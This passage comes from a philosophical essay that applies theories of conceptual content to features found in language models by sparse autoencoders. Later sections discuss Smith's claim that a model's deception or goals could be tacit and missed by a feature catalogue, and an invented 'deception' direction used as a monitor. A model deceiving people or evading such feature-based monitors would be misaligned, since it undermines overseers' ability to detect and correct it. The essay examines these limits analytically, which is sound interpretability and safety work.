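A small invented network shows how this could work for a feature. Suppose that a feature for Arabic script is also weakly active on Hebrew letters. It receives two signals: *a*, which is 1 for Arabic letters and 0 otherwise, and *r*, which is 1 for letters of any script written from right to left. Its strength is

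f = ReLU(4a + r − 0.5)

so an Arabic letter gives 4.5 and a Hebrew letter gives 0.5. If we cut the connection from *r*, Hebrew falls to 0 but Arabic still gives 3.5. If we cut the connection from *a*, both give 0.5. To stop Arabic from activating the feature we have to cut both connections, and then Hebrew no longer activates it either. The Hebrew link depends on the Arabic link and not the other way round, so the feature means Arabic script and its response to Hebrew is an error.

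Now replace *r* with a signal *h* that is 1 only for Hebrew letters, and raise the weight on *a* from 4 to 5 to make up for what Arabic letters lose:

f = ReLU(5a + h − 0.5)

An Arabic letter still gives 4.5 and a Hebrew letter 0.5. But if we cut the connection from *a*, Arabic falls to 0 while Hebrew stays at 0.5. Neither link depends on the other, so on Fodor's theory the feature does not mean Arabic script. It resembles the neuron that responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. A list of the Arabic and Hebrew texts that activate the feature would be the same for both networks, so a researcher would have to alter the connections to tell the networks apart.

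Some philosophical objections to asymmetric dependence matter more for networks than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes one objection, that the theory is circular. It is hard to see why foxes would trigger a brain event only because dogs do, unless we say that the event means *dog* and that people mistake foxes for dogs. But that explanation uses meaning to explain meaning. In the invented network, the weights alone produce the asymmetry, so this objection has less force there.

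Direct intervention is harder for the theory to handle. A microelectrode could presumably trigger almost any brain event, whether or not dogs also trigger it, and this would violate the second condition. Steering raises the same problem for features, because a researcher can switch on feature 3,450 by hand in a model that no longer responds to Arabic at all. A defender would have to restrict the theory to causes that arrive as ordinary input.

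The hardest objection concerns the steps between a cause and its effect. Dogs affect the brain only through patterns on the retina, in the ear and so on. If there were just one such pattern, the theory would imply that the unit means the pattern and not the dog. Similarly, a language model receives text only as numbers that stand for tokens. If engineers gave Arabic letters new numbers, the link from the script to the feature would break, but the link from the old numbers would remain. Under the theory, the numbers are therefore a better candidate than the script for the feature's content. But many different numbers activate the feature, each through its own link, so there may be no single link on which all the others depend, in which case the theory implies that the feature has no content.

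The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that philosophers have not agreed on how to separate the causes that determine content from other causes. Atomists need some way to do this, though it need not be Fodor's.

### How far labelling follows the causal theory

Researchers usually label a feature by looking for what its most activating passages have in common. This is close to asking what causes the feature to be active, and they ask it about one feature at a time. The practice therefore treats content much as a causal theory does, although few researchers would describe it that way. The match is incomplete because automatic labeling often also uses the feature's effects, namely which tokens it makes more or less likely.

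Labellers also tend to use a different statistic from the one a causal theorist might choose. Robert Rupert's best test theory, from 1999, applies to concepts of natural kinds, such as animal species. It holds that a symbol means the kind that triggers it most reliably. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a creature meets three kinds of thing. The first triggers a symbol on 4 of 6 meetings, the second on 3 of 3 and the third on 1 of 4. On Rupert's theory, the symbol means the second kind. But the first kind accounts for half of the symbol's eight appearances, so someone who labelled the symbol from those appearances would probably name the first kind.

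The 81% figure for feature 3,450 is the share of its active tokens that are in Arabic script, not the share of Arabic-script tokens on which it is active. The two measures agree fairly well here. Arabic script is so rare in the data that an 81% share makes the feature over 3,000 times as likely to be active on a token of Arabic script as on any other token. A feature for a common topic could have an equally high share and still be inactive on most instances of that topic.

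A list of causes also cannot distinguish two contents that always go together. Water is H₂O, so whatever responds to one responds to the other, yet Jacob points out that a person can believe that a mug contains water without believing that it contains H₂O. Fodor's answer was that the two concepts have the same content and differ only as vehicles. Bilgrami objects that we can tell there are two vehicles only from how the person reasons with them, so Fodor's answer depends on their role in reasoning. This objection is less convincing for features, because researchers can tell two directions apart without studying how the model reasons. But the atomist must still accept that two features with exactly the same causes and different effects on the output would have the same content, so content could not explain the difference in behaviour.

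### Meanings built from smaller meanings

Before Fodor became an atomist, he and Katz defended the decompositional view, on which word meanings consist of simpler ones, in *The Structure of a Semantic Theory* (1963). Their best-known example is "bachelor", which has four senses: a man who has never married, a young knight serving under another knight's standard, someone with a first academic degree, and a young male fur seal without a mate in the breeding season.

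Each sense's entry has two kinds of parts. Markers such as (Human), (Animal) and (Male) recur across the vocabulary and account for its systematic relations. For example, "aunt" and "uncle" have the same entry except that one has (Female) where the other has (Male). A dictionary without that distinction would list every such pair as synonyms. The other parts, called distinguishers, record what is particular to one sense, such as the details about the seal.

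Katz and Fodor called the parts "atomic concepts", and Begley notes that Katz often compared his theory with physical atomism and chemistry. An atom in this sense is a smallest part, so using the phrase does not commit them to atomism about content.

Large dictionaries of features suggest a modern version, which Grindrod calls the feature composition view. Here the activation for a word is a weighted sum of features, and the word's meaning is the corresponding combination of their contents:

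king ≈ w₁ · masculine + w₂ · royal + w₃ · leader + w₄ · head of family

Context can change the mixture. In Grindrod's example, "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model might remove "ferocious" and "dangerous" from "lion" and add "cuddly" and "soft". The view also fits an older finding about word vectors, that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen".

Decomposition alone cannot explain where content comes from. If "royal" consists of still simpler features, the same question arises about those, and if it gets its content from "king", the account is circular. So some features must get their content in another way, and causal links are an obvious candidate. Combining decomposition with causal links would also help causal theorists explain thoughts about things that don't exist. Unicorns cannot cause thoughts, but a thought of a unicorn could consist of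 parts for a horse and a horn, each with its own causes.

### Why Fodor gave up decomposition

By the time he wrote *Concepts*, Fodor (1998) thought that almost everyone in cognitive science was wrong about what concepts are, whether they took them to be definitions, prototypes or abstractions from systems of belief. In *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, Horsey (2006) separates two theses in Fodor's alternative. The first is that content consists entirely of lawful links between mind and world, and the second is that the concepts behind single words have no internal structure. Someone could accept the first thesis for a small stock of basic features and hold that all other concepts are built from them. Fodor instead applied it directly to the concepts behind single words, such as *red* and *cow*.

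Some of Fodor's reasons concerned definitions. If "unmarried" is part of the meaning of "bachelor", then "no bachelor is married" is true because of what the words mean. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine had argued that any explanation of this kind of truth relies on sameness of meaning, which can't itself be explained without relying on this kind of truth. Fodor accepted the argument and concluded that no two concepts are connected by meaning alone. For example, two is necessarily a prime number, but a child can have the concept *two* without the concept *prime*.

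Definitions have also been hard to find. Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, granted that "bachelor" has one but thought that the great majority of general names do not. Grindrod reports that there is little psychological evidence that children learn basic meanings first and then assemble complex ones from them.

Everything red is coloured, so "coloured" looks like part of the meaning of "red". The residuum problem is to say what the rest of the meaning, the residuum, could be. It would have to separate red from the other colours, but it is hard to see how anything could fit the residuum without being coloured. If nothing could, the residuum picks out red things by itself and "coloured" is redundant. Fodor doubted that the residuum was even a possible meaning.

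Grindrod considers how someone who takes features to be parts of meanings might reply to these objections. Quine's argument would fail if research on language found a real basis for connections of meaning, as Noam Chomsky thought it might, and features could be part of that basis. Definitions may have failed because philosophers treated each part as either present or absent, whereas a feature contributes by degree. Features found in large amounts of real text are also a new kind of evidence, which can be weighed against the lack of support from psychology.

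But composition by degree does not solve the residuum problem, and Grindrod thinks it may make matters worse. If the "king" activation contains some amount of "royal", one can halve that amount, and it is unclear what being half as royal would mean. He leaves the problem open. One possible reply is that the strength reflects how much royalty matters in the context, so it might be lower for a king on a chessboard. But then the strengths describe how the model is using the word on that occasion rather than proportions in the word's meaning.

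Subtracting one part of an activation always leaves a vector, whether or not anyone could state its meaning. For example, if the activation for "red" is 2 × "coloured" plus 3 × some other direction, removing the first part leaves the second. Storing "coloured" separately may also be useful even if it is redundant, because later layers could then treat all colour words alike by reading one direction. Redundancy that would be a fault in a definition is therefore not necessarily a fault in a code. This makes the residuum problem a much stronger reason to doubt that features define words than to doubt that models store words as sums of features.

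### The word "growing"

Grindrod's sentence from *Moby-Dick*, in which the narrator is growing grim, shows how strongly real features respond to one word. The four active at "growing" were:

| Feature | Strength, as a percentage of its maximum | Label written by a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 347 | 45.44 | "grow" or "grown" |
| 3139 | 12.43 | Word endings with "-ing" |
| 3962 | 15.02 | Words predicting "me", "myself" or "I" (marked as uncertain) |
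| 3663 | 8.29 | Physical verbs related to the human body |

Each percentage is relative to that feature's own maximum, so the four are not shares of a whole. The labels are also rough. A language model described feature 3663 as responding to physical actions and states that involve force or effort, which does not fit growing grim. When Grindrod looked at the feature's strongest examples, he found verbs that apply to parts of the body, as in "her nostrils flared".

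If we take away feature 347, what remains is roughly a verb ending in "-ing" that concerns the speaker's body, which would fit "aching" just as well. If we take away the other three features instead, we still have "grow". Grindrod sees a similar problem to the residuum problem here, since feature 347 supplies so much of the meaning that the others add little.

This result counts against decomposition but fits Fodor's later atomism fairly well. If *grow* is a concept without parts, we would expect a single unit to carry most of it. The support is weak, however, because it comes from one hand-picked word in a single-layer model. Hu and colleagues' results point the other way, since most of the units of meaning they tested required more than six directions.

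Larger dictionaries do not seem to supply basic meanings either. Grindrod drew 25 features at random from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Some have labels for ordinary concepts, such as salt and roofs. Others are labelled as sports injuries and their consequences, the keyword "namespace" in computer code, and aviation regulations and pilot credentials. He attributes such narrow features partly to the size of the dictionaries. The largest dictionary in a 2024 Anthropic study had 34 million features, far more than the number of words whose meanings they might combine to form, so the features did not have to be few and general. Even a dictionary designed to make some features more general had a feature in its most general group for error handling in a particular method of compiling code.

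### The strong feature hypothesis

Atomism allows each feature to have its content independently, but this doesn't imply that everything a model has learned has a feature, or that a complete list of features would explain the model. Both would be true under what Smith calls the "strong feature hypothesis", which holds that networks represent everything they compute with as directions, and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand in isolation. He is unsure whether many researchers would defend this hypothesis outright, but he thinks some of their plans rely on it, such as the proposal to make a model safe by checking every one of its features.

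Part of his case against the view is that a large enough SAE could learn a separate direction for every data point without helping anyone understand the model better. He compares this to Borges's story about Funes, a man with a perfect memory who gives every number its own name and cannot see why that defeats the purpose of a number system. Even an accurate label may explain little. A feature labelled "Arabic" might respond only to certain characters or also to grammar, and readers could not tell which from the label. A causal theorist could test this with scrambled Arabic letters, which would activate a feature for characters but not one that depends on grammar.

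Smith's deeper objection is that a system can know something without having any unit that represents it. He takes this from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit. A chess program might look up a stored rule for how knights move, or it might have a collection of habits that together produce only legal knight moves. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, may prefer one move to another because of a long search through possible continuations, and there may be no place inside it where one could find the reasons. Smith thinks goals and deception could be tacit in the same way.

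Defenders of large catalogues can reply that language models state facts for which researchers have not yet found any feature, and Anthropic's researchers have suggested that there may be orders of magnitude more features than the 34 million in their dictionary. Smith accepts this inference only if every fact a model can state has its own direction, which is the point in dispute. *Toy Models of Superposition* offers a possible definition of a simple concept by defining a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron. This definition does not depend on which concepts people find simple, but it assumes that such properties exist, which Smith doubts. Elhage and colleagues also argue that for any model with polysemantic neurons, one can conceive of a larger model that computes the same function with a neuron for each feature. Even if so,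 this would not show that the smaller model is easy to interpret.

Smith thinks directions for many interesting concepts exist and current methods can find them. He works on SAEs and hopes they succeed. An atomist who makes claims only about particular features can accept nearly everything he says. His objections count against the further inference that if a catalogue of a model's features has none for deception, the model will not deceive anyone.

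## The view that a feature's content depends on the whole network

Fodor took Quine's argument to show that none of a word's connections to other words belong to its meaning, while holists take it to show that all of them do. If the holists are right, and the same holds inside a neural network, then what feature 3,450 represents depends partly on features that have nothing to do with Arabic.

### From some inferences to all of them

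Anyone who understands "dog" will infer "Rover is an animal" from "Rover is a dog". *Meaning Holism* sets out the main argument for holism in terms of such inferences:

1. Some of an expression's inferential connections belong to its meaning.
2. If some of them do, all of them do.
3. So all of them do.

Atomists usually deny the first premise and molecularists the second.

Pairs of expressions that name the same thing support the first premise. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both name Venus, but a person can deny that they are the same star without contradicting themselves. Fodor and Lepore (1991), who are critics of holism, give the usual explanation in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, which is that the two expressions have different roles in the language, since only the first supports the inference "it rises in the morning". Words such as "unless" and "of" also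 support holism, because nothing in the world corresponds to "unless" in the way that dogs correspond to "dog". This second point is weaker for features because a feature can respond lawfully to the token "unless", although its content might then be the word and not what the word means.

According to the second premise, no one can draw a line between the inferences that make up a word's meaning and those that reflect beliefs about the world. The traditional line is the analytic/synthetic distinction. An analytic statement, such as "no bachelor is married", is true because of what its words mean, while a synthetic statement, such as "no bachelor has walked on Mars", is true because of the facts. If the distinction holds, "unmarried" can be part of the meaning of "bachelor" without "has not walked on Mars" being part of it too.

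Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, called belief in the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements a dogma. An analytic statement can be defined as one whose denial contradicts itself. But "some bachelor is married" does not have the form of a contradiction, as "some unmarried man is married" does. We can turn the first sentence into the second by replacing "bachelor" with "unmarried man" only if they mean the same. The definition therefore relies on sameness of meaning, and Quine concluded that self-contradiction, in the broad sense required here, is no clearer than analyticity.

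Quine also argued from the way people test statements. Suppose a pan of water boils when the thermometer reads 95 degrees. We could give up the belief that water boils at 100, but we could also decide that the thermometer is wrong or that the altitude lowered the boiling point. The observation bears on all these beliefs together, and Quine held that observations test science only as a whole. If a statement's meaning consists in the observations that would confirm it, then no statement has its meaning on its own.

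Even someone who accepts the analytic/synthetic distinction might not find enough analytic truths to tell one word's meaning from another's. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, points out that "cats are animals" and "cats are grown-up kittens" exactly parallel "dogs are animals" and "dogs are grown-up puppies". Connections like these would not, on their own, distinguish "cat" from "dog". "Dogs bark" would, but nobody counts it as analytic. Block's examples are names of natural kinds, for which traditional claims of analyticity are weakest, so the point may not extend to words like "bachelor".

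The step from "some" to "all" is open to challenge. Fodor and Lepore compare it to slippery slope arguments, since the lack of a principled difference between two groups does not show that everything belongs to one of them. Nobody can say how many grains make a heap, but there are heaps. The comparison is imperfect, because Quine objected that there are no clear cases on the analytic side, rather than that the boundary is vague. That makes his attack more powerful but less useful to holists. If no inference is true by meaning alone, one could just as well agree with Fodor that no inference belongs to meaning. The holist argument therefore depends mostly on its first premise, that some inferences do.

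*Meaning Holism* identifies another gap in the argument for holism. Refuting atomism and molecularism would show only that a change in one word alters the facts on which all the other meanings depend. Those facts could change while the meanings stayed the same, just as the median of a set of numbers can stay the same when one of the numbers changes. To close the gap, a holist needs a positive account of what meaning is, and language models have inspired one.

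### Meaning from patterns of use

The philosopher Eli Dresner defines holism as the view that certain relations among all or many of a language's expressions are part of what makes them mean what they do. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, argue that language models treat meaning in this way. Behind the models is the distributional hypothesis, that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. Their simplest illustration counts how often each word on the left appears near each word along the top:

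| | paws | bark | wing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| cat | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| bird | 0 | 10 | 47 |

Each row marks a point in a space, as an activation does. To compare two rows, one can multiply them entry by entry, add the products and divide the sum by the lengths of both rows. The result, their cosine similarity, is 1 if the rows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It is 0.61 for "dog" and "cat" but only 0.06 for "cat" and "bird".

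Suppose writers began to call birds' feet "paws", so that the first number in the row for "bird" rose from 0 to 50. The similarity of "cat" and "bird" would rise to 0.76, and "bird" would replace "dog" as the closest neighbour of "cat". The row for "cat" would not change, because nobody would have written anything new about cats. But if a word's meaning consists in its relations to other words, the meaning of "cat" would have changed.

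Grindrod and colleagues treat a word's relations to other words, rather than its coordinates, as its meaning. Rotating all the points together can change every coordinate, but it preserves the angles and distances between words. Musil (2020) similarly argues in *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* that a single vector has no significance outside its model, because training starts from random numbers and gives the same word a different vector each time.

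Neural networks learn from the same kind of evidence, though they do not store a table of counts. Word2vec, a small network from 2013, learns a vector of perhaps 300 numbers for each word by predicting words from their neighbours. A transformer, the design behind current language models, starts from one vector per token and repeatedly mixes in information from the surrounding text. Grindrod and colleagues regard this as a refinement of the distributional approach, though they note that chatbots also go through other kinds of training.

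One version of word2vec predicts the surrounding words from a given word, and the other predicts a missing word from its surroundings. Musil classed the first as holistic and the second as atomistic, and suggested that this might explain why the first did better on tests of meaning. But Grindrod uses the second version to introduce his holist reading. Both versions learn from which words occur together, so the direction of prediction is a weak reason to assign them to opposite theories of meaning.

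The stronger reason for holism about language models is that a model trained only on text has no contact with dogs or cats, so it learned whatever its vectors represent from relations among tokens. An atomist can reply that something in the input still causes a feature to activate, but that input consists of tokens, which again raises the problem of how the feature could represent anything else.

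### Are features further nodes in the network?

The feature composition view seems to offer a rival account, in which "king" gets its meaning from features such as "royal" rather than from its nearness to "queen". It would not rule out holism completely, because every word might bear some relation to every basic meaning. But Katz and Fodor had in mind a system in which most words lack most of the basic meanings.

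Grindrod proposes that features are meaningful units on a par with words, not more basic than them. He thinks they differ from words mainly in that the model has no stored vector for them. His examples of very specific features suggest that features are poor candidates for a stock of simple meanings. He also cites Anthropic's 2024 study, in which features with related meanings lay near one another, as words do. In his account, words and features form a single network, with stronger links between those closer in meaning.

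This shows that a holist can accommodate features, but not that a feature's content depends on its links, because items with independent properties can also form a network of similarities. For example, mountains have their heights independently, but we can still link those of similar height.

Grindrod raises the difficulty that if features are directions and every direction is a feature, there would be infinitely many features, and it is hard to see how they could be the nodes of a network. There would be infinitely many because there is always another direction between any two. For example, (0.71, 0.71) lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another direction lies halfway between (0.71, 0.71) and (1, 0).

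Grindrod replies that most of these directions mean nothing. We should not expect a meaningful feature exactly halfway between the features for salt and air conditioning, or even one between those for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall, which lie close together. The space is continuous, but the meanings in it are mostly separate points. He allows for exceptions such as "tall", whose threshold can shift smoothly with context.

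The reply depends on intuitions about which meanings are possible, but a model might represent something that people find unnatural. Superposition provides a better reason, because an activation halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning" may contain both, as in a text about sea air corroding a cooling unit. An SAE with those two directions could reconstruct the activation without a third direction.

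But this assumes that "salt" and "air conditioning" are the right directions. In a dictionary that had a direction for salt damage to cooling units, the point halfway between them would be a feature. The list of nodes therefore depends on the choice of dictionary, and so would the content of every feature on the list. Some intermediate directions may also be meaningful, such as one for orange between red and yellow. Holism is compatible with this, because Dresner's definition requires relations among expressions but not a countable set of nodes. In a continuous region, a holist could appeal to distances. The difficulty is more serious for Grindrod's network than for holism in general.

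### Does nearness create content or reflect it?

An atomist can say that features for salt and pepper may lie close together because they respond to similar texts, even though neither depends on the other. Two thermometers in adjoining rooms likewise give similar readings because each responds to the air around it.

Grindrod and colleagues acknowledge a version of this worry about words. Word distributions may only simulate meaning, or the meanings may come first and explain the distributions. They set both possibilities aside to examine objections to holism. The second is plausible for English, because people write "bark" near "dog" on account of what the words already mean, and a model trained on their writing reconstructs the pattern.

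Features are different because, before training, a model has no meanings of its own for its geometry to reflect. This makes it more plausible that the relations create the content. But an atomist can again reply that the relations among words may explain how training produced a detector for salt without being part of what the detector represents.

The geometry does affect how a network can use its features. Later layers read an activation through weighted sums, which give similar results for similar directions. Two directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are about 0.45 apart. If the weights in a sum form a vector of length 1, the result for either direction can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, but the two results can differ by at most about 0.45. Nearness therefore limits how differently the network can treat the two features at this first step, though later steps may magnify the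 difference. If use determines content, nearness is a sign of similar content. It isn't the source of that content, because the sum would give the same result for one direction even if the other were not a feature.

Nearness also omits the direction of inference, which the original argument for holism relied on. "Dog" supports the inference to "animal", but not the reverse. Similarity is symmetric, and Grindrod describes his network as undirected. The work on circuits that he cites is a better match for inference, because the links it traces have a direction and concern what a feature does. When a model completed a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, researchers traced activity from features for capitals and states to one for Texas, which then made "Austin" more likely.

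Similar surroundings are also an imperfect guide to meaning. Grindrod and colleagues counted the words within ten places of each word in Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*. The word closest to "know" was "understand", with a similarity of 0.952, but "it" was second at 0.943, ahead of "see" and "think". The novel is unusually repetitive and the method is simple, so larger models should do better. But the result shows that words can be close because of grammar or frequency as well as meaning. A holist about features therefore has a stronger case if they tie content to the causal links between features and treat nearness as evidence.

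### What happens to "this direction encodes deception"

Suppose that researchers find a direction that is more active on accounts of lies than on honest ones, and that adding it to a model's activations makes the model give more false answers. They report, "This direction encodes deception." The case is invented, but it has the usual form. A holist would treat its parts differently:

| Part of the report | What a holist makes of it |
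| --- | --- |
| The direction is more active on accounts of lies | Survives unchanged |
| Adding it leads to more false answers | Survives as a finding about this model, with its other features in place |
| It represents deception | Holds relative to this model, and usually only approximately |
| It still represents deception after further training | Needs new evidence about the direction's relations to other features |
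| It would represent deception whatever else the model represented | Fails |

To deceive someone is to try to make them believe something false, so a holist would want to know how a direction labeled "deception" interacts with features for belief, intention and trust, among many others. Suppose that in one model the direction is active only when features for a speaker's intention are also active, while in another it depends only on features for false statements. The first direction is closer to deception and the second to falsehood. Testing both on honest mistakes would probably reveal the difference, and an atomist would accept that evidence too. Holists and causal atomists disagree only about directions that have the same causes but different effects. A holist can treat these as having different contents, but a causal atomist can't.

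A reworded report might read: "In this model, this direction is more active on accounts of lies, and adding it leads to more false answers. Its links to the model's other features resemble the links between 'deception' and other English words." The first sentence gives the original evidence, but the second makes a new claim that the original experiments barely support.

A monitor that flags texts like those in the experiment needs only a direction that responds to them reliably. Whether the direction represents deception matters more when researchers expect it to behave like such a representation in new situations. If engineers then train the model to bluff at poker, the direction's response to the old texts might stay the same while its links to intention and trust change. A holist would want to examine those links again before keeping the label "deception". The instability objection concerns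 whether every small change of this kind alters the content. Holists usually answer it by requiring similar rather than identical content.

### The pet fish objection

A language is compositional if the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Fodor and Lepore regard compositionality as non-negotiable because it explains how people can understand new sentences, and why a language that can express "John loves Mary" can also express "Mary loves John".

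Inferences do not seem to combine in this way. From "it is a pet fish" we can usually infer that the animal weighs less than three ounces. We cannot infer this from "it is a pet" or "it is a fish" alone, and it does not seem to follow from combining the inferences that each supports. If meanings are compositional and inferential roles are not, meanings cannot be inferential roles. The same example appears in a parallel dispute in psychology about prototypes, the typical examples that people associate with a concept. Hampton (2017) explains in *Compositionality and Concepts* that the typical pet fish is something like a goldfish, which is not just the typical pet combined with the typical fish.

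Fodor and Lepore's example is the belief that brown cows are dangerous, which they also put in terms of probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 10,000 cows and 10,000 brown things, but only 20 brown cows. Nineteen of the brown cows are dangerous, and nothing else is. The probability of being dangerous is then 0.0019 for a cow, 0.0019 for a brown thing and 0.95 for a brown cow, and the third probability can't be calculated from the first two alone.

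A holist could say that meaning consists only in analytic inferences, which are compositional. "Brown cow" implies "brown animal" because "cow" implies "animal". But this relies on the distinction between analytic and other inferences, which the argument for holism rejected. Fodor and Lepore conclude that the argument fails whether or not the distinction is sound. If it is sound, the second premise is false. If it is not, there are no analytic inferences for meaning to consist in, and compositionality rules out the other inferences, so the first premise is false.

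Block replies that a holist's "pet" already has a richer inferential role than the objection allows. The role includes "weighs less than three ounces if it is a fish", so combining "pet" with "fish" gives the inference that a pet fish weighs less than three ounces. The cow example works the same way. On the theory that Fodor and Lepore discuss, the role of "this cow is dangerous" includes its probability given every other sentence, and its probability given "this is brown" is already 0.95. Excluding such conditional facts from the role would require assuming that some inferences don't belong to meaning, which is to assume that holism is false.

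This answers the objection as stated, but does not explain how anyone understands a new sentence. Block shows how a word's role could contain the roles of all the sentences in which it appears, so that one could find a sentence's role by looking it up in the role of one of its words. He accepts that such a lookup does not explain understanding, and distinguishes the claim that word meanings determine sentence meanings from an account of how people represent and combine them. A holist needs a separate psychological theory to provide that account.

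Robert Brandom, another philosopher who ties meaning to inference, gives up strict compositionality. According to *Meaning Holism*, he argues that a phrase's meaning depends on the meanings at the level of complexity below it, not just on the meanings of its own parts. The meaning of "pet fish" could then depend on "bowl" and "ounce" as well as "pet" and "fish". Brandom thinks this is enough to explain how people learn a language and form new sentences. His critics can still reply that atomistic theories have so far given much more detailed accounts of how sentences get their meanings.

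Transformers offer a partial model of Brandom's proposal. At the word "fish" in "pet fish", a layer adds information from "pet", and later layers can add what the model learned about such animals in training. The result depends on the two starting vectors and on weights shaped by training on many other words, so neither vector needs to contain the fact that pet fish are small. The model can apply the same procedure to phrases that were not in its training data, so it does not need strict compositionality to handle them. An atomist could accept this description and still hold that each feature has its content independently of the others.

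## The view that a small group of relations fixes content

To understand "Monday", a person has to know that it comes after Sunday and before Tuesday, but not that koalas live in Australia. Molecularists think most contents depend on a few relations in this way.

### Where to draw the line

A molecularist needs a rule for deciding which relations count. Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, regards this as the view's main difficulty, because the traditional rule was the analytic/synthetic distinction, which Quine attacked. Without a rule, nothing stops the group from growing until it includes every relation.

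*Notes to Meaning Holism* points out that small groups can also add up to a large one. Suppose that each feature's content depends on five other features, each of which depends on five more. If the groups never overlap, after five steps feature 3,450 depends on 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 of the other 4,095 features in its dictionary. A molecularist can avoid this if the dependence runs one way and ends, or if the members of each group depend only on one another.

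The days of the week look like a closed group, and here the structure of a network might supply the missing rule for which relations fix content. Researchers can measure which of the network's representations belong together without deciding which sentences are true by virtue of their meaning.

### The circle of days

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE directions that point in similar ways, then rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order when activations were rebuilt from one of these groups. Other groups gave the same result for the months and for the years of the twentieth century.

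Locating a point on a circle takes two coordinates. If Monday is at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so the second is needed to tell them apart, and neither coordinate corresponds to a concept by itself.

Engels and colleagues call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. The latitude and longitude of place names would therefore count as two features if they are independent, as they might be, and dog breeds would count as separate features if they are never active together, which might also be the case.

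This suggests a rule for the molecularist, that only the relations inside a single irreducible feature fix a content. Irreducibility can be measured, but real activations satisfy its definition only to a degree, and Engels and colleagues concede that the degree may be subjective. Even seven perfect points on a circle would not fully satisfy the definition, because a straight line through two of them would isolate 2/7 of the activations in fewer dimensions. The rule also treats cases that seem alike differently. A dog can't be both a poodle and a terrier, just as a day can't be both Monday and Tuesday, but only the days would form a group.

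### How models use the circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by giving them 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. GPT-2 solved 8, about as many as it would by guessing, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

The researchers then changed the day inside the two models that could do the task. They trained a probe to find the circle in the activation at the word "Monday", moved the activation to another day's position on the circle, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the problems. In early layers, this shifted the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a problem about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answers indicated that the angle determines which day the model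 uses.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months as ordinary numbers and then converts the sum to a month, rather than moving that many places around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the part of the activation that carries the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a problem about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases. The circle for the answer appeared only several layers after the model had done the sum.

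The two results are compatible, since a model could read the starting day from a circle and then do the sum with numbers. But they make the days look less like a closed group. Removing 28 neurons in one layer cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, and fifteen of those neurons also met the researchers' threshold for importance in the weekday problems. If causal links decide which relations count, then the relations between "Monday" and numbers count as well as those between "Monday" and the other six days. A molecularist could reply that the dependence runs one way, because a model could add 6 and 8 without having any concepts of days.

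### Seven separate points

The days may be seven contents or seven values of one continuous quantity, depending on what lies between them. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a curve through the average activations for the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation along the curve, the model's answers passed through the days in order, but when they moved it in a straight line between two days, the answers jumped between days that are not neighbours. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, as if position on the circle also reflected the time of day.

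Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue against this continuous reading. Wurgaft and colleagues had intervened close to the model's output. When Gupta and colleagues instead moved along the curve in an early layer, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much as the time of day did. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push off the circle, along a direction for "late" or "early", changed it by one to two hours.

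There is good evidence that no meaningful points lie between the days of the week, but it covers only this one case. Gupta and colleagues caution that days are discrete, so a concept such as colour might behave differently. Seven separate points are also compatible with atomism, since an atomist can treat each one as a vehicle with its own content.

Another of their experiments seems to favour the molecularist, but its result is also compatible with atomism. They took passages of web text that ended in the name of a day and substituted each of the other six. The preceding text moved all seven activations together and largely preserved their arrangement. When the researchers subtracted this common movement, the scatter among activations for the same day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. A day's position relative to the others is therefore a better guide to which day it is than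 its position alone. But an atomist can describe an activation for Monday as the sum of two parts, one for the context and one for Monday, and the experiment doesn't favour either description.

The arrangement may be less fixed for other concepts. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) report in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* that such structures change shape with context.

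### Does "Monday" have content apart from the other six days?

The origin of these circles bears on how small the relevant group is. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace them to how often words occur together. For months, this depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Four seasons show how a circle follows. Suppose that each season scores 4 for association with itself, 2 with its neighbours and 1 with the opposite season:

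| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
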